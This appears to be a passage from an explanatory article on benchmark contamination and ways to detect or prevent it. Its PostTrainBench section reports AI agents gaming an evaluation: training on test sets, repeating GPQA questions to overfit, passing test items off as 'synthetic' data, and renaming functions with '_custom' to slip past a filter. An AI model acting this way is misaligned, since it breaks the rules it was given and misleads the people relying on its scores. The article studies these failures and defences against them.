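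Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, describes the CursorBench tasks as ambiguous jobs that span several files, collected from real sessions in Cursor's software. If some of those sessions involved Cursor's own code, a snapshot of the codebase taken afterwards could contain finished solutions. A snapshot taken before them would contain only the starting code, which the model is given during the test anyway, though familiarity with the code would still help. Cursor did not say which applies.

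Even with the snapshot removed, Grok 4.5 has another advantage. Cursor trained it on trillions of tokens of data about how people and agents use its software, and draws the benchmark's tasks from the same kind of activity. This is training on the test task even if the training data and the benchmark don't overlap, and competitors don't have the data. Cursor has since reported that a later model, Grok 4.7, scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1. Readers can't measure its progress over Grok 4.5, because the earlier announcement gave no score.

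### AI agents that trained on test data

Developers increasingly leave the choice of training data to AI agents. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one processor. The agents had to raise the model's score and could use any kind of training, but they could not train on the test data. A separate language model then audited each run's code and data for violations.

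BFCL, a test of how well a model calls software functions, has a subset on Hugging Face that is labelled "train" but contains the evaluation data. One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, made the Soofi S mistake by training three of the four base models on this subset, even though the agents generally showed that they knew the rule against using test data.

Other violations are harder to attribute to a misleading label. When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, the auditing model flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents. Most often, an agent downloaded the test set and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of GPQA's main set ten times and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to GPQA. Some agents wrote test questions into their scripts as "synthetic" examples. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 did this after adding "_custom" to the function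 names, without changing the logic or test cases.

That small change is enough to get past a simple filter. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own check for HumanEval, which searched the training data for the exact names of more than 70 functions, each followed by a bracket. The check would have missed a function with "_custom" at the end of its name.

Two other methods are closer to the boundary between contamination and ordinary practice. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the numbers of the BFCL items its model had failed and generated training data aimed at those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, and it resembles the adaptive reuse of a test set described in the section on theory, since information about the test reached the model through its scores. In another run, the same agent used a public collection of coding instructions that contains problems derived from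 HumanEval. A human developer could easily use such a collection without knowing that it contains them.

Rank and colleagues gave each flagged run the score of the untrained base model, so the violations the auditor caught did not raise any agent's average. They acknowledge that the auditor's mistakes could still distort the ranking. On BFCL, the base models averaged 1.5% and the best agent averaged 75.9%, so wrongly flagging a single run could erase a large legitimate gain.

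Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules. Their results only weakly support this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average score and no flags.

### Lists of permitted splits

The Soofi S consortium now checks each dataset against a list of permitted splits taken from the benchmark's original publication, instead of choosing splits by name. This deals with the cause of the incident and would have kept out all four benchmarks. A similar list would have prevented the mistake with BFCL.

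A list works only for data that a developer knowingly takes from a benchmark, so it misses web pages that quote test items and other people's collections that include them under another name. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to mix 309 fine-tuning tasks, notes that some datasets appear in more than one collection. RTE, for example, is in both FLAN and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, so a developer who removes it from one may still train on it through the other.

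The list also needs updating when people change how they use a benchmark. The 4,500 problems that OpenAI moved into its training set are still test items in MATH's original split. A developer who follows the original split will leave them out, while one who follows OpenAI's will train on them, and both can say that they used only permitted data.

### Searching the training data for copies

The consortium also searches its final training mixture for runs of words that appear in its evaluation suite's tests. This check would probably have missed the paraphrased and translated GPQA questions. It also wouldn't have covered TruthfulQA, BLiMP or the Inverse Scaling tasks, which are not in the suite.

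Developers who search for shared words must decide how much overlap counts. For Tülu 3, a set of post-training recipes from 2024, the Allen Institute for AI looked for runs of eight tokens that appeared in both training and test data. It treated a test item as matched if more than half of the item's tokens lay in runs shared with a single training example. A training dataset counted as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of the items in any benchmark. The institute then removed either the whole dataset or the matching examples.

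The 2% rule keeps the harm from any one dataset small. With the accuracies used above, leaving 2% of a test in the training data adds 0.6 points to the score. But the rule applies to each dataset separately. Ten datasets that each matched a different 1.9% of a benchmark would all pass, but together they would expose 19% of it and add 5.7 points to the score. A limit on the total overlap across all datasets would prevent this.

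Embedding searches can find paraphrases and translations of benchmark items. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on these can raise scores even on items the model never saw. But embedding searches also return items that are merely on the same subject, and the Tülu 3 team had trouble telling paraphrases from ordinary questions of the same kind when it tried them.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes NVIDIA's two-stage search of the models' post-training data against 30 benchmarks. Two similarity measures first produce a broad shortlist of pairs, each containing a training sample and a benchmark question, and a language model then judges every pair. The search removed 20,671 samples, which matched 1,808 questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. The samples were only 0.09% of the data, but the questions were 6.0% of the benchmarks. If a model had learned all of those questions,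 then with the same accuracies its scores would be inflated by an average of 1.8 points, with more on some benchmarks and none on others.

One reason NVIDIA gives for the search is that its developers use the same benchmarks to monitor training and to choose between versions of a model. If test items have inflated one version's score, the developers may release it instead of a better one.

Even a two-stage search depends on how broadly its judge defines a match. It can also miss matches that don't make the shortlist, and it covers only the data searched. Comparing every document in a pretraining corpus with every test item in this way takes a lot of compute.

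### Marker strings

Some benchmark makers put a unique string of random characters in each file. Developers can then delete any document that contains the string, and outsiders can prompt a model with the start of it. A model that completes the string has almost certainly trained on a document containing it.

Marker strings take almost no effort to add and produce very few false alarms. Developers can use them to find whole files that somebody has copied to another website, but only if the copy keeps the marker and the developer looks for it. People who quote a question on a forum leave the marker out, as do programs that extract the questions and answers from a file to paraphrase them. A model that can complete the string may have learned it from a web page about the benchmark that contains none of the questions.

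### Withheld answers and private tests

A benchmark's makers can publish the questions and withhold the answers, or withhold both. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 on privately held HellaSwag items. GPT-4 scored 95.6% on the public validation set, which OpenAI had excluded from training, and about as well on the private items. The similar scores are good evidence that leaked items did not inflate the public score.

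Withholding only the answers gives limited protection, because a developer can pay experts to answer the questions, have a stronger model answer them, or train a model on its own most common answers, as Wang and Heckel did. Keeping the questions private as well prevents this until someone tests a model over the internet, which sends the questions to its developer's servers. Testers then have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them.

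Keeping a test private doesn't remove the advantage of practice on similar questions. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that it also makes results harder to verify independently. They also criticise benchmarks whose makers keep replacing the questions, because this takes a lot of work and makes it difficult to compare a new model with one from two years ago. SWE-bench Verified was public when OpenAI found its faults, and similar faults in a private test could go unnoticed for much longer.

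### Contamination-resistant formats

In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed publishing benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from. Standard training needs the text of the question, because the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. But to answer a question, the model needs only some of the numbers it calculated while processing the text. Most of these are in its *key-value cache*, which stores two lists of numbers for each token at each layer of the network.

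The benchmark's makers would have an "anchor" model read each question, then publish the model's cache, one further list of numbers for the last token, and the correct answer in plain text. A tester would load the cache and the list into a model, which would continue as if it had just read the question. Because each model has its own internal numbers, testers of other models would first need to convert the anchor's numbers mathematically into their own model's. The proposal draws on evidence that different networks come to represent information in similar ways.

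This would stop the most common form of accidental contamination, because a program that collects text from the web would not find the questions. It offers much less protection against someone who wants them. In a standard language model, the first layer's part of the cache depends only on each token and its position. If the anchor model is public, anyone can calculate the first-layer entries for its entire vocabulary and look up which token matches each published entry. A developer could also hold the published numbers fixed and train a model to produce the plain-text answers that go with them.

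The translation between models would also add error to the scores. Two models a point apart could switch places if translation lowered one's score by 3 points and the other's by 1. Models similar to the anchor would probably lose the fewest points, which would give their developers an advantage unrelated to ability. Testers could estimate the loss by giving each model some questions in both forms, but those questions would then be public.

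### Statistical detection

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can look for traces of a benchmark in the model. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose CoDeC, a method that measures how confidently a model predicts an item from a dataset, then adds other items from the same dataset to the prompt and measures again. If the dataset is new to the model, the added items usually raise its confidence, because they show what such items look like. If the model trained on the dataset, they may lower its confidence by disrupting what it has memorised.

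Zawalski and colleagues report that CoDeC scores clearly separate the datasets a model trained on from those it didn't. NVIDIA used CoDeC on Nemotron 3.5 alongside its search of the training data. The method works without access to that data, but it needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. It scores a dataset as a whole, so it doesn't show how many points the model gained. It may also be less reliable when a model has trained on a benchmark's official training split, since the test items are so similar that the examples would add little to what the model had already learned.

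A detector that works well on one kind of model may not work well on another. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), three of four other detectors did little better than guessing on a contaminated reasoning model, with average AUCs between about 0.47 and 0.57. The fourth, which needs a second model for comparison, reached 0.88.

False alarms also add up when a tester checks many benchmarks. A detector that wrongly flags a clean benchmark 5% of the time would flag one or two out of 30 for a model with no contamination. A single positive result is therefore a reason to examine the training data, but weak grounds for an accusation.

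A test that finds no contamination can also mislead. Comparing scores on original and reworded questions can miss training on paraphrases. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that the effect of leaked items can return after fine-tuning, so the finished model needs to be tested separately.

### Disclosure of overlap

Developers can also publish the results of comparing their training data with their tests. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes a table showing, for each exam, the share of questions that appeared in the training data and separate scores for the questions that did and did not. Readers can see where overlap was common without access to the training data.

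Tables that compare scores on contaminated and clean questions are less informative when few clean questions remain. GPT-4's training data contained four of the five essay-style questions on the AP US History exam. The model scored 94.7% on those four and 100% on the other one, so the comparison depends on a single question. For most of the academic benchmarks, OpenAI estimated the overlap from samples of 1,000 items. These tables are also only as reliable as the search used to find the overlap, and they can't show whether training on the contaminated questions also raised scores on the clean ones.

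Cursor warns readers about one benchmark in a footnote, but they can't work out the size of the effect from it. Publishing the training data discloses much more, and in the case of Soofi S it let outsiders find an error that the developers' own monitoring had missed. Members of the consortium quoted by The Decoder regard this as evidence that openness works.

The consortium's original release of QA-base included paraphrases of all of GPQA in two languages, labelled as training data. The corrected version leaves them out, but anyone who downloaded the original may still have them, and a developer who trains on that copy will be training on paraphrased GPQA questions without ever having used GPQA directly.
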